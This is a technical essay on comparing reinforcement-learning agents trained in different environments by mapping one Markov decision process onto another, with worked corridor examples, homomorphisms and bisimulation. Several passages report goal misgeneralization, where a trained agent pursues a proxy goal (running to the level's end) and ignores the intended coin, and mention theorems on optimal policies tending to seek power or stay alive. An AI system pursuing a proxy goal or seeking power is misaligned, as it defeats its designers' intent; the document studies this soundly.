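# Comparing agents trained in different environments by mapping one decision process onto another

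## The question and the parts needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Suppose one agent has learned in a simple environment and another in a richer one, with more to see or more to do. The question is whether the second agent's behaviour contains the first's, meaning that the second agent does what the first would do whenever the two are in corresponding situations.

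Most of the difficulty is in defining "corresponding". The usual approach is to write each environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description with a fixed list of parts, and to define a correspondence as a function that maps each state of the rich environment to a state of the simple one. Anyone can then check what the function preserves. Reusing learned behaviour raises the same problem of translating between states. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can't readily use a behaviour from one task's states in another task, because the states are different objects.

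### Horswill's robot

Ian Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995) is an early treatment of the problem from robotics. It studies Polly, a mobile robot that gave tours of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to turn towards whichever side had more free floor. A common method matches features between the images from two cameras and calculates each feature's distance. That takes a lot of computation, and the laboratory's carpet looked blank from a distance, so the floor had no features to match. Polly used a method that needed less computation. In each column of pixels of a single image, it searched upwards from the bottom until it found visible texture. A taller blank stretch meant more free floor in that direction.

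Horswill wanted to know when the method that needs less computation would steer the robot the same way as the one that needs more. He simplified the second method into the first in steps, each of which required the environment to meet a condition. Height in the image can replace distance if every object rests on the floor. A texture detector can replace an obstacle detector if the obstacles have texture and the carpet has none. The robot, Polly, depends on both conditions, although neither appears in its program.

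Once someone has written the conditions out, they predict how the robot will do in a new building. On a patterned carpet the texture step fails and the height step survives, so an engineer could swap in a colour detector and leave the rest alone. Horswill calls the set of environments in which an agent works its habitat. If $H_g$ is the habitat of the general mechanism, $H_s$ that of the specialised one, and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the conditions, then

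$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_n.$$

The formula guarantees that the specialised agent works wherever the general one works and all the conditions hold. The specialised agent may also work elsewhere, so the formula can't prove that it fails.

Horswill used the method mainly for analysis after the fact. He said he rarely understood his sensors and environment well enough for his first guess at an algorithm to be robust, and he thought a derivation from plausible but false conditions was wasted effort. He had also built Polly himself, so he could take its program apart step by step. People who study trained agents mostly can't do this, because a neural network isn't divided into steps with a condition attached to each. To compare two trained networks, they usually have to start from the environments and what the agents do in them.

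### A corridor with three cells

In one of Horswill's examples, a robot in a corridor of numbered offices can move up one office, move down one, or stay put. A shorter corridor with a reward at the end is enough to introduce every part of an MDP.

The corridor, M, has cells 1, 2 and 3 in a row from left to right. The agent has two actions, left and right. Each moves it one cell, except that moving left from cell 1 leaves it there. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move gives a reward of 0.

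An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The states of M are its cells. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and in M each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward can depend only on the present state and action. M meets this condition. For example, an agent in cell 2 faces the same transition probabilities and rewards whether it started there or came from cell 1.

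The discount factor, written $\gamma$, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In M it is 0.9. If an agent receives rewards $R_1, R_2, R_3$ and so on, its return is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

A reward of 1 on the first move therefore counts as 1, on the second move as 0.9, and on the third as 0.81.

A policy gives a probability for each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in every cell". Agre and Horswill point out in *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997) that a policy models what an agent does but not how it does it. A lookup table, a planning program and a neural network can all have the same policy.

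The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy. Under the policy "always go right", the first move from cell 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so cell 2 has value 1. The first move from cell 1 gives no reward and puts the agent in cell 2, whose value is discounted by 0.9 because it is one step away. Cell 1 therefore has value $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. No policy gives either cell a higher value.

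The coin-tossing policy takes slightly more work, because the agent can wander back and forth. Write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two values. Half the time a move from cell 2 collects the reward, and half the time it leads back to cell 1:

$$v_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9\, v_1, \qquad v_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9\, v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9\, v_2.$$

The solution is $v_1 \approx 0.65$ and $v_2 \approx 0.79$.

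Regret measures how far a policy falls short. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it as the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the policy in question. For three policies in M this gives:

| Policy | Value of cell 1 | Value of cell 2 | Regret from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
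| Toss a coin | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Regret has another common meaning. In work on how fast agents learn, such as *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it is how much less reward an agent collects over all its learning episodes than it would have collected by following the best policy throughout. Comparing two finished policies requires the definition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use.

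### Two richer corridors

N stands for the richer environment in any comparison. Two versions of N are useful because they differ from M in opposite ways.

The lamp corridor has the same cells, actions and rewards as M, plus a lamp on the wall that is lit or dark with equal probability at each step. A state is now a cell together with the condition of the lamp, so cell 2 splits into "cell 2, lit" and "cell 2, dark". The lamp affects neither movement nor reward, so ignoring it gives back M exactly. Both versions of cell 2 have value 1, and both versions of cell 1 have value 0.9.

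A variant makes the lamp matter a little. When it is lit, a move to the right fails with probability 0.1 and the agent stays where it is. In "cell 2, dark" the value is still 1. In "cell 2, lit" the agent collects the reward at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise has to try again a step later, under a fresh lamp. If $v$ is the value of that state,

$$v = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + v),$$

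which gives $v \approx 0.99$. "Always go right" remains the best policy. But the two versions of cell 2 are no longer interchangeable, and ignoring the lamp now loses some information about the environment.

In the coin corridor, a coin lies at one end, in cell 1 or cell 3, and stays there for the whole episode. The agent can see which side the coin is on. Entering the coin's cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; the other end is an ordinary dead end. A state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's side. The corridor is an exact copy of M when the coin is on the right. When the coin is on the left, the corridor is a mirror image of M, and the best action from the middle cell is left.

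If the agent saw its cell number but not the coin, "cell 2" would cover two situations in which the same move has different results. The cell number alone would therefore violate the Markov restriction.

### Three claims that run together

When people say that one agent's behaviour carries over from a simpler setting, they may be making any of these claims:

1. The two environments are related.
2. Two given policies, one from each environment, are related.
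3. Training in the two environments will produce related policies.

A map from N to M settles only the claim about environments, but it is still useful because the other claims are hard to state without it. For example, an agent that walks left in N, where the coin is on the left, is doing the same thing as an agent that walks right in M only under a map that pairs left with right.

The coin corridor shows why the map doesn't settle the claim about policies. Suppose one agent's policy is "go to the coin" and another's is "always go right". While the coin is on the right, both policies choose the same action as the best policy in M in every state. If the coin is on the left and both agents start in the middle, the first agent walks to the coin and earns 1, while the second walks to the empty end and keeps pushing against the wall, earning 0, with a regret of 1. The environment and the map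 are the same for both agents, so the only way to find out which policy an agent has is to look at the policy in states where the two candidates differ.

The claim about training is harder still, since it concerns policies that don't exist yet. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment very similar to the coin corridor. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

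Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain how training can allow this. "Reach the right-hand end" is a proxy goal. Training gives no signal against the proxy in a level where every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as in every episode of the coin corridor with the coin on the right. They also prove that a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training only gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If the revealing levels make up no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training, then at least one policy that training could settle on still pursues the proxy after deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because which policy an agent actually learns also depends on the biases of its network and training algorithm.

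When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for a displaced coin much more often. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. In the coin corridor, how often training puts the coin on the left is part of how episodes start, and it doesn't appear in the transition probabilities or the rewards. The map to M is therefore identical whether the agent meets a left-hand coin never, in 2% of episodes or in half of them, though the resulting agent may be quite different.

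An MDP also omits the order of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, in 276 different pairings. Agents trained on two goals kept some attraction to features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a colour or a shape, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. The mazes are simple, and the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. Still, two agents trained on the same pair of tasks in different orders can end up with different preferences, and no map between the tasks would show that difference.

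The choice of learning algorithm also matters, at least inside the network. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents in one maze that has an exact map to a smaller MDP. The agents' networks were identical up to their output layers. One agent used DQN, which learns the values of actions and picks the action with the highest value. Its network responded similarly to states that the map merges. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and its network grouped states by their best action. Both agents learned to solve the maze, so comparing their policies there could easily miss this difference.

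## Writing each environment down as a decision process

In the corridor example, the states, actions and rewards were given. For a real agent, someone has to choose them for each environment, and these choices largely determine the result of the comparison. For example, a map from N to M can't use a distinction that the description of N leaves out.

The choice of time step affects both the states and the discount factor. If someone records the corridor twice per move, the description needs extra states for an agent halfway between two cells. Those states must include the direction of travel, because the next position depends on it. A discount of 0.9 per move becomes $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, per step.

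Actions raise a similar problem. If the action in M is "move one cell" and the action in N is "set the motor voltage", one action in M corresponds to a long sequence of actions in N. Rewards involve a choice of units. Doubling every reward in N doubles every value and regret but doesn't change the best policy.

### How merging states can break the Markov property

Some choices of state don't give an MDP. Vereecken and colleagues describe a deterministic example with five states (1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4) and two actions, a and b. From state 1, action a leads to 2a and action b leads to 2b. Taking action a in 2a leads to state 3 with a reward of 0, while taking it in 2b leads to state 4 with a reward of 1.

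Merging 2a and 2b into a single state 2 breaks the Markov property, because the result of action a in state 2 then depends on the action taken in state 1. If the agent took action a in state 1, action a in state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 1 and earns 0. If it took action b in state 1, action a in state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 0 and earns 1. An MDP needs a single probability of reaching state 3 and a single expected reward for action a in state 2, so the merged process isn't an MDP.

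One repair is to take a weighted average of the probabilities and rewards of 2a and 2b, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, action a in state 2 leads to state 3 half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5. The result is a valid MDP, but it misrepresents state 1. Both actions there now lead to the same state, so the choice between them appears not to matter. But in the original environment, an agent that takes action a on its second move earns 0 if it started with a and 1 if it started with b.

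Adding the last action to the state would fix this example, but some cases need a much longer memory. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes four states of which the middle two are merged. One action takes the agent from either outer state into the merged pair and, if repeated, keeps it there. The other action takes the agent out. An agent that has just come in from the left is certain to go back out on the left. Without that history, and with random actions, the probability that it goes out on the left is 0.5. If the agent repeats the first action a thousand times before leaving, predicting where it comes out requires remembering where it was more than a thousand steps ago.

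Allen and colleagues call an abstraction Markov if the history adds nothing to what the present merged state reveals about the original state. They prove that two conditions are together enough for this. Write $x$ and $x'$ for two successive states of N, and $z = f(x)$ and $z' = f(x')$ for the merged states that contain them. For every policy that treats merged states alike, and at every time step, the conditions are

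$$P(a \mid z, z') = P(a \mid x, x') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(z' \mid z)}{P(z')} = \frac{P(x' \mid z)}{P(x')}.$$

The left equation, the inverse-model condition, requires the merged states before and after a move to carry as much information about the action as the original states do. The right equation, the density-ratio condition, requires the previous merged state to carry no information about which of the states inside $z'$ the agent has reached. When both hold, the merged process is itself Markov.

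The four-state example meets the inverse-model condition because only one action can cause each transition, but it fails the density-ratio condition because an agent that came from the left can only be in one of the two middle states.

Allen and colleagues also turned the conditions into a training objective for neural networks. In a 6 × 6 grid, an agent using states learned from noisy images did as well as one that received its true coordinates. Training on the inverse-model condition alone worked about as well there, though the four-state example shows that it can fail elsewhere.

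The lamp corridor meets both conditions. The variant where a lit lamp makes one in ten moves to the right fail does not meet the inverse-model condition. If an agent stays in cell 1 while the lamp is dark, it must have tried to move left, but if the lamp is lit, it may have tried to move right. Merging the lit and dark versions of each cell is still safe, because the lamp changes at random at every step and its current setting can't be predicted from the history. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a merge that fails them isn't necessarily unsafe.

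### Whether the analyst chooses the model

If different descriptions of one environment give different answers, a comparison might reflect the analyst's choice of description more than the agents themselves. People have argued over this problem in discussing power-seeking theorems, which start from the structure of an MDP and derive what the best policies tend to do, such as staying alive, across many reward functions.

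A commenter called ofer objected that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling decisions. If a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the analyst includes the blog in the state, then no two histories lead to the same state. The diagram of states becomes an evenly branching tree in which every state has equal power, so the theorems no longer predict anything.

Turner (2021), in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, replied that the analyst is not free to choose the MDP. An agent that plays Pac-Man receives observations in one encoding, such as screens of the game, and sends actions in another. If the next observation depends only on the present one and the latest action, the two encodings and the dynamics of the game determine the MDP. Turner treats the suggestion that being caught by the red ghost is really five googolplex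 different end states as a testable claim about the encoding, and a false one.

Another commenter replied that the choice has only moved to the interface, since somebody decided what the agent would observe. A cruder encoding of Pac-Man might have had just three states. Turner agreed that no single architecture is the right one. But anyone who proposes a different model must either dispute the dynamics or mean that the agent will actually receive a different encoding.

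The variant lamp corridor mostly supports Turner. For an agent with a lamp sensor, the MDP has two versions of each cell, one with the lamp dark and one with it lit. For an agent without the sensor, it has only one, and a move to the right works with probability 0.95. Under "always go right", cell 2 is worth about 0.995 to the agent without the sensor, which is the average of the values of the dark and lit versions. Anyone can measure these numbers by running the agents.

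The critics have a better case if the lamp keeps its condition for the whole episode. An agent without the sensor then fails on its first attempt to go right with probability 0.05. If it fails, the lamp must be lit, so the next attempt fails with probability 0.1. The cell number is no longer a Markov state, and Turner's argument doesn't determine an MDP. The analyst could add the history of moves to the state, treat the lamp as a hidden variable, or keep the cell number and accept an average. These choices give different versions of N, which may relate to M in different ways.

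Turner's argument also requires agreement on where the agent ends and the environment begins. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that programs for Atari games often shrink the screen image before the neural network receives it. This step can count as part of the agent or the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the best policy and its value may differ. The expected return of a fixed policy, averaged over the starting states, doesn't depend on the boundary.

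In the coin corridor, the regret depends on where the boundary between agent and environment lies. Suppose the agent starts in the middle, the coin is equally likely to be at either end, and a first processing step discards the coin's position. The policy "always go right" has an expected return of 0.5 wherever the boundary lies. If the processing step belongs to the agent, the environment supplies the coin's position and the best policy has an expected return of 1, so the regret is 0.5. If the step belongs to the environment, the best policy is to try one end and, if it is empty, walk to the other. The reward then comes on the first or third move, so the expected return is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.81) = 0.905$ and the regret is 0.405.

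In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further than Turner's critics, arguing that even whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior commitments, including where to draw its boundary and which goals count as meaningful. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The problem is smaller for two agents that are already trained, because once the analyst has stated the boundary, others can check what crosses it.

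### Environments that no agent can tell apart

Hidden variables are harder to check, because an agent's experience may be compatible with several versions of them. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, studies this in partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the agent may not observe the full state. Armstrong calls two environments equivalent if, under every policy, each sequence of actions and observations has the same probability in both, which means an agent can't find out which of the two it is in.

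One of Armstrong's examples works like a pair of machines, each with two buttons. The agent presses one button once, and a light shows red or green with equal probability. In one machine, each button's color is drawn independently. In the other, a single hidden draw sets both buttons to red or both to green before the agent arrives. A lone agent with one press can't tell the machines apart.

If two agents faced the same draws but pressed different buttons, their colours would always match on the machine with the single draw and match half the time on the other. Armstrong calls environments counterfactually equivalent if even a group of agents sharing the same draws couldn't distinguish them by comparing results. The two machines are equivalent but not counterfactually equivalent, because they differ in what would have happened if the agent had pressed the other button.

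Armstrong proves that, for any fixed number of turns, every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to one in which only the initial state is random. The proof lists in advance how every chance event would turn out, for each state, action and turn, and encodes this list in the initial state, so that everything afterwards is deterministic. The number of states can become enormous. For a single turn, the general method turns the five states of the machine with independent draws into 488,281,250, although a deterministic version made by hand needs only eight.

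For the variant lamp corridor, the list would record when the lamp will be lit and which moves to the right will fail. An agent that can't read the list has the same experience as before. But a move to the right from cell 2 works with probability 1 or 0, depending on the list, instead of 0.9 or 0.95. A map that ignores the list therefore doesn't preserve the transition probabilities, even though no agent could tell apart the two descriptions it connects.

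An analyst can end up with the deterministic description by accident. As Jiang notes, a copy of a simulator's memory includes the state of its random-number generator. If the analyst uses that copy as the state, the environment becomes deterministic, and its best policy can act on the simulator's random events before they happen. An ordinary agent's regret against that policy would include reward it lost only because it couldn't predict those events.

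### Moving agents between deterministic and stochastic settings

Armstrong's deterministic environments still have a random initial state. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments with no randomness. They ask whether one can convert agents from one version of reinforcement learning to another while preserving which agents do better.

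Their conversion, which they call a transformation, consists of two functions. One turns each agent $\pi$ of the old framework into an agent $\pi^*$ of the new one, and the other turns each environment $\mu$ of the new framework into an environment $\mu_*$ of the old one. For any two agents $\pi$ and $\rho$, the converted agent $\pi^*$ must do worse than $\rho^*$ in $\mu$ exactly when $\pi$ does worse than $\rho$ in $\mu_*$. Further conditions exclude trivial cases, such as converting all agents into equally good ones.

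Alexander and Pedersen compare four frameworks, one for each combination of deterministic or stochastic agents with deterministic or stochastic environments. Transformations exist for only five of the twelve ways to go from one framework to another, and no two frameworks have transformations in both directions.

The corridor M illustrates one of the impossible cases if rewards are not discounted. Suppose a stochastic agent in cell 2 tosses a biased coin once, then always goes right with probability $p$ and always goes left otherwise. Its expected total reward is $p$. Agents with $p = 0.3$, $0.33$, $0.333$ and so on get steadily better, but all of them do worse than an agent with $p = 0.6$. Now suppose these agents are converted to deterministic agents in a deterministic environment with whole-number rewards, so that every total is a whole number. The converted agents' totals would have to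 keep rising forever while staying below the total of the converted $p = 0.6$ agent, which is impossible for whole numbers.

The proof depends on whole-number rewards, and Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the result holds for fractions. The proof also uses undiscounted totals, so it doesn't apply directly to a corridor with a discount factor of 0.9. The result doesn't rule out comparing one particular stochastic agent with one deterministic agent, because it concerns transformations, which have to work for all agents at once. The result is still a good reason to record whether a policy makes random choices, especially since the same network may sample its actions during training and always take the most probable one in tests.

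### What to record before comparing

The Markov property can be tested on data, but the existing tests miss some violations. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) measures whether earlier observations help to predict the next one once the present observation and action are known. Mysore tried the score on 16 combinations of simulated task and learning algorithm, adding noise that carried over from one step to the next. The score rose reliably with the strength of the carry-over in 7 combinations. It fell in 8, because the part of the method meant to remove only legitimate patterns also removed the noise.

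*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) uses a different test, which compares two ways of estimating values that agree when observations are Markov. The test fails to detect that the agent lacks information it needs in an environment called Parity Check, because every observation there has an expected return of zero. Adding almost any one-bit memory lets the test detect the problem. A low score on either test is therefore only weak evidence that observations are Markov, and repeating the test with some memory added helps.

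The analyst should write down the following choices for both environments before looking for a map. The examples describe the variant lamp corridor for an agent without a lamp sensor.

| Choice to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary between agent and environment | The agent begins where it receives the cell number |
| State, including any memory | Cell number, no memory |
| Actions | Left and right |
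| Time step and discount factor | One attempted move, 0.9 |
| Rewards and end of episode | 1 for entering cell 3, which ends the episode; otherwise 0 |
| Starting states | Cell 1, with the lamp lit or dark with equal probability |
| Sources of chance | A move to the right fails with probability 0.05; the policy is deterministic |
| Reason to think the state is Markov | The lamp changes independently at every step |

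## Choosing the relation between the two environments

After describing both environments, the analyst has to decide what a map between them should preserve. A strict requirement justifies strong conclusions about policies but rules out most pairs of environments, and loosening it to admit more pairs weakens those conclusions.

### Simple reduction

Agre and Horswill use one of the simplest requirements. Their environments are deterministic, so an action is a function that takes each state to the next one. A map $f$ from the states of N to the states of M is a simple reduction if every action $a$ of N has a corresponding action $b$ of M such that, for every state $s$ of N,

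$$f(a(s)) = b(f(s)).$$

On the left, the agent acts in N and then the analyst applies the map. On the right, the analyst applies the map first and then the agent acts in M. Both orders must give the same state.

For a king on an empty chessboard, a map that keeps the king's row and drops its column is a simple reduction, because the king's new row depends only on its old row and the move. Dropping the lamp from the lamp corridor would also be a simple reduction if the lamp simply alternated between lit and dark.

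A simple reduction lets an agent in N reuse a policy for M. In each state of N, the agent applies $f$, looks up the policy's action in the resulting state of M, and takes a corresponding action of N. Agre and Horswill state that if the policy reaches the goal in M, the carried-over policy reaches the goal in N. This holds only if every state that $f$ merges with a goal state is also a goal state, a condition they leave out. Suppose the king has to reach one corner of the board. A policy that depends only on the row can bring it to the right row but leave it in the wrong column forever.

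Simple reduction suits deterministic environments in which the task is to reach a goal. It doesn't handle rewards or random events, such as a lamp changing unpredictably.

### Homomorphism

Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, extends the idea to probabilities and rewards. A homomorphism from N to M has two parts. One is a function $f$ from the states of N to the states of M. The other is a set of functions $g_s$, one for each state $s$ of N, which match the actions available in $s$ to the actions available in $f(s)$. Every state and action of M must have at least one counterpart in N. For every state $s$ and action $a$ of N, and every state $y$ of M, the functions must satisfy

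$$p_M(y \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = y} p_N(s' \mid s, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_M(f(s), g_s(a)) = r_N(s, a),$$

where $r$ is the expected reward. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the states of N that the map merges into $y$.

In the lamp corridor, $f$ removes the lamp from the state and each $g_s$ leaves the actions unchanged. Moving right from "cell 1, lit" leads to "cell 2, lit" or "cell 2, dark" with probability 0.5 each, so the total probability of reaching cell 2 is 1, as in M. The other moves match in the same way, so this mapping is a homomorphism.

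In the variant where a lit lamp makes one in ten moves to the right fail, the same map is not a homomorphism. The chance that a move to the right succeeds depends on the lamp, but M can have only one probability for both versions of a cell. Merging the two versions still gives a valid MDP, but a homomorphism requires merged states to behave exactly alike, not just to match on average.

### Reflecting the coin corridor

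The functions $g_s$ can match actions differently in different states. Ravindran calls this a key innovation, since earlier definitions of equivalence for MDPs required the same action to have the same effect in both states. The coin corridor example shows why this matters.

A map from the coin corridor to M can't drop the coin's side and keep only the cell number, because the reward for a move from cell 2 depends on where the coin is. Matching the actions differently doesn't help. The episode ends at cell 1 if the coin is on the left, but cell 1 is two moves away from the reward if the coin is on the right, and no single state of M can represent both cases.

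A map that uses the coin's side does work. When the coin is on the right, leave everything as it is. When it is on the left, reflect the corridor and swap the two actions:

$$f(c, \text{coin right}) = c, \qquad f(c, \text{coin left}) = 4 - c.$$

The half with the coin on the right is already a copy of M, so only the moves with the coin on the left need checking:

| Move in N, coin on the left | Result in N | Matching move in M | Result in M |
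|---|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 2 | Enters cell 1, reward 1 | Right from cell 2 | Enters cell 3, reward 1 |
| Right from cell 2 | Cell 3, reward 0 | Left from cell 2 | Cell 1, reward 0 |
| Left from cell 3 | Cell 2, reward 0 | Right from cell 1 | Cell 2, reward 0 |
| Right from cell 3 | Stays in cell 3, reward 0 | Left from cell 1 | Stays in cell 1, reward 0 |

Every line agrees, so the reflection map is an exact homomorphism. Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms* gives a similar example in two dimensions, a square grid with the goal in one corner that is symmetric about the diagonal through the goal. Moving east from a cell on one side of the diagonal matches moving north from its mirror image. No two cells can merge unless the action maps vary by state.

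The method also works when actions have random results, as in one of Ravindran's examples, which has four states. From $s_1$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability 0.8 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.2, and action $a_2$ has these probabilities reversed. In $s_2$, action $a_1$ has an expected reward of 0.8 and leads to the final state $s_4$ with probability 0.8, otherwise back to $s_1$. Action $a_2$ has an expected reward of 0.2 and leads to $s_4$ with probability 0.2, otherwise back to $s_1$. In $s_3$, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A homomorphism can therefore merge $s_2$ with $s_3$ by matching $a_1$ in one to $a_2$ in the other. Both actions in $s_1$ then lead to the merged state with certainty, so they merge too. This reduces the process from eight state-action pairs to four.

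### Why the best policy carries over

A policy for M becomes a policy for N by lifting. In state $s$, the agent looks up $f(s)$, finds the probability that M's policy gives to each action there, and passes that probability to the matching actions in $s$:

$$\pi_N(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_M(g_s(a) \mid f(s))}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions in $s$ that have the same match as $a$. Ravindran divides the probability equally only to make the lifted policy unique. Any other division works as well.

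If a policy is optimal in M, its lifted version is optimal in N. Ravindran proves this by induction on the number of moves left. Let $Q_k(s, a)$ be the best expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when $k$ moves remain, including this one, and let $V_k(s)$ be the maximum of $Q_k(s, a)$ over all actions $a$. The induction shows that $Q_k^N(s, a) = Q_k^M(f(s), g_s(a))$ for every $k$.

For $k = 1$, this is just the condition on rewards. Now suppose it holds for $k - 1$. Every action of M has a counterpart in N, so the largest values agree too: $V_{k-1}^N(s') = V_{k-1}^M(f(s'))$. Grouping the next states by where $f$ sends them gives

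$$\begin{aligned} Q_k^N(s, a) &= r_N(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_N(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}^N(s') \\ &= r_N(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{y} \Big( \sum_{s' :\, f(s') = y} p_N(s' \mid s, a) \Big) V_{k-1}^M(y) \\ &= r_M(f(s), g_s(a)) + \gamma \sum_{y} p_M(y \mid f(s), g_s(a))\, V_{k-1}^M(y) \\ &= Q_k^M(f(s), g_s(a)). \end{aligned}$$

The third line uses both conditions in the definition. As $k$ grows, discounting makes these numbers converge to the best returns achievable with no limit on the number of moves. An action is therefore best in $s$ exactly when its match is best in $f(s)$. An optimal policy for M takes only best actions, so the lifted policy does too.

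If we replace the maximum with the policy's average, the same argument shows that any policy has the same value in M as its lifted version has in N. Under the reflection map, "always go right" lifts to "go to the coin", which is worth 0.9 from the far end of the corridor and 1 from the middle. Choosing left or right with equal probability in every cell lifts to the same random policy in N, and is worth 0.65 from the far end and 0.79 from the middle, as before.

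Equal values aren't enough to carry a policy across. In the coin corridor, the middle cell is worth 1 wherever the coin is, but the best action is to move right in one case and left in the other. The analyst can also check a homomorphism from the transition probabilities and rewards, whereas finding which states have equal best values usually requires solving N first.

A homomorphism is the right relation when M is meant to be a simplified version of all of N and the analyst wants to carry over the best policy without loss.

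### Bisimulation

Sometimes neither environment is a simplification of the other. Suppose a second corridor has a radio instead of a lamp, and the radio plays one of three stations at random at each step. This corridor has three versions of each cell where the lamp corridor has two, and the probabilities are thirds instead of halves. The two corridors differ only in details that don't matter, but no homomorphism exists between them in either direction.

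Bisimulation covers this case. Computer scientists devised it to compare programs that run at the same time, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs. The two processes must have the same actions. A relation pairs states of one process with states of the other, so that every state is in at least one pair. Two states belong to the same group if a chain of pairs connects them. The relation is a bisimulation if, for every pair of a state $s$ and a state $x$, every action $a$ and every group $C$,

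$$r_1(s, a) = r_2(x, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_1(C \mid s, a) = p_2(C \mid x, a),$$

where $p(C \mid s, a)$ is the total probability of moving into the group. For the lamp and radio corridors, pairing all states that have the same cell number meets both conditions.

Ravindran proves that two MDPs have a bisimulation between them exactly when some third MDP (here M) is a homomorphic image of both, with actions left unchanged. A pair of homomorphisms can therefore do everything a bisimulation can, and Ravindran considers homomorphisms the simpler notion. Bisimulation is convenient if the analyst wants to compare two rich environments without working out what they have in common.

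The usual definition can't pair the two mirror-image halves of the coin corridor, though, because actions must keep their names. Ravindran points out that relating state-action pairs, instead of states alone, removes this limitation.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, had already used the same condition within a single MDP, to find the smallest process they could get by merging its states.

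### One-way simulation

Homomorphism and bisimulation both fail if N has a useful option that M lacks. Suppose N is the jump corridor, which is the same as M except for one extra action, jump, that takes the agent from cell 1 straight into cell 3 and earns 1 on the first move. In M, no action from cell 1 earns anything, so jump has no match. But an agent in the jump corridor can still do everything an agent in M can.

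Segala and Lynch (1994), in *Probabilistic Simulations for Probabilistic Processes*, study relations that hold in one direction only. For M and N, a simulation is a relation between their states such that if state $x$ of M is related to state $s$ of N, then for every action $b$ in $x$ there is an action $a$ in $s$ whose possible results match those of $b$. Their processes have labels on moves instead of rewards, so comparing MDPs also requires a condition on rewards. The simplest is that $a$ and $b$ have the same expected reward.

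To match results that involve chance, the definition uses a weight function $w$. It divides the probability of each next state $x'$ of M among the next states $s'$ of N. The weight $w(x', s')$ can be positive only if $x'$ and $s'$ are related, and the totals must come out right on both sides:

$$\sum_{s'} w(x', s') = p_M(x' \mid x, b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{x'} w(x', s') = p_N(s' \mid s, a).$$

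*Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (2019) works through an example. One process moves to $x_1$ or $x_2$ with probability 1/2 each, and the other moves to $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 1/3 each. State $x_1$ is related to $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $x_2$ is related to $s_2$ and $s_3$. These weights work:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
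| $x_1$ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

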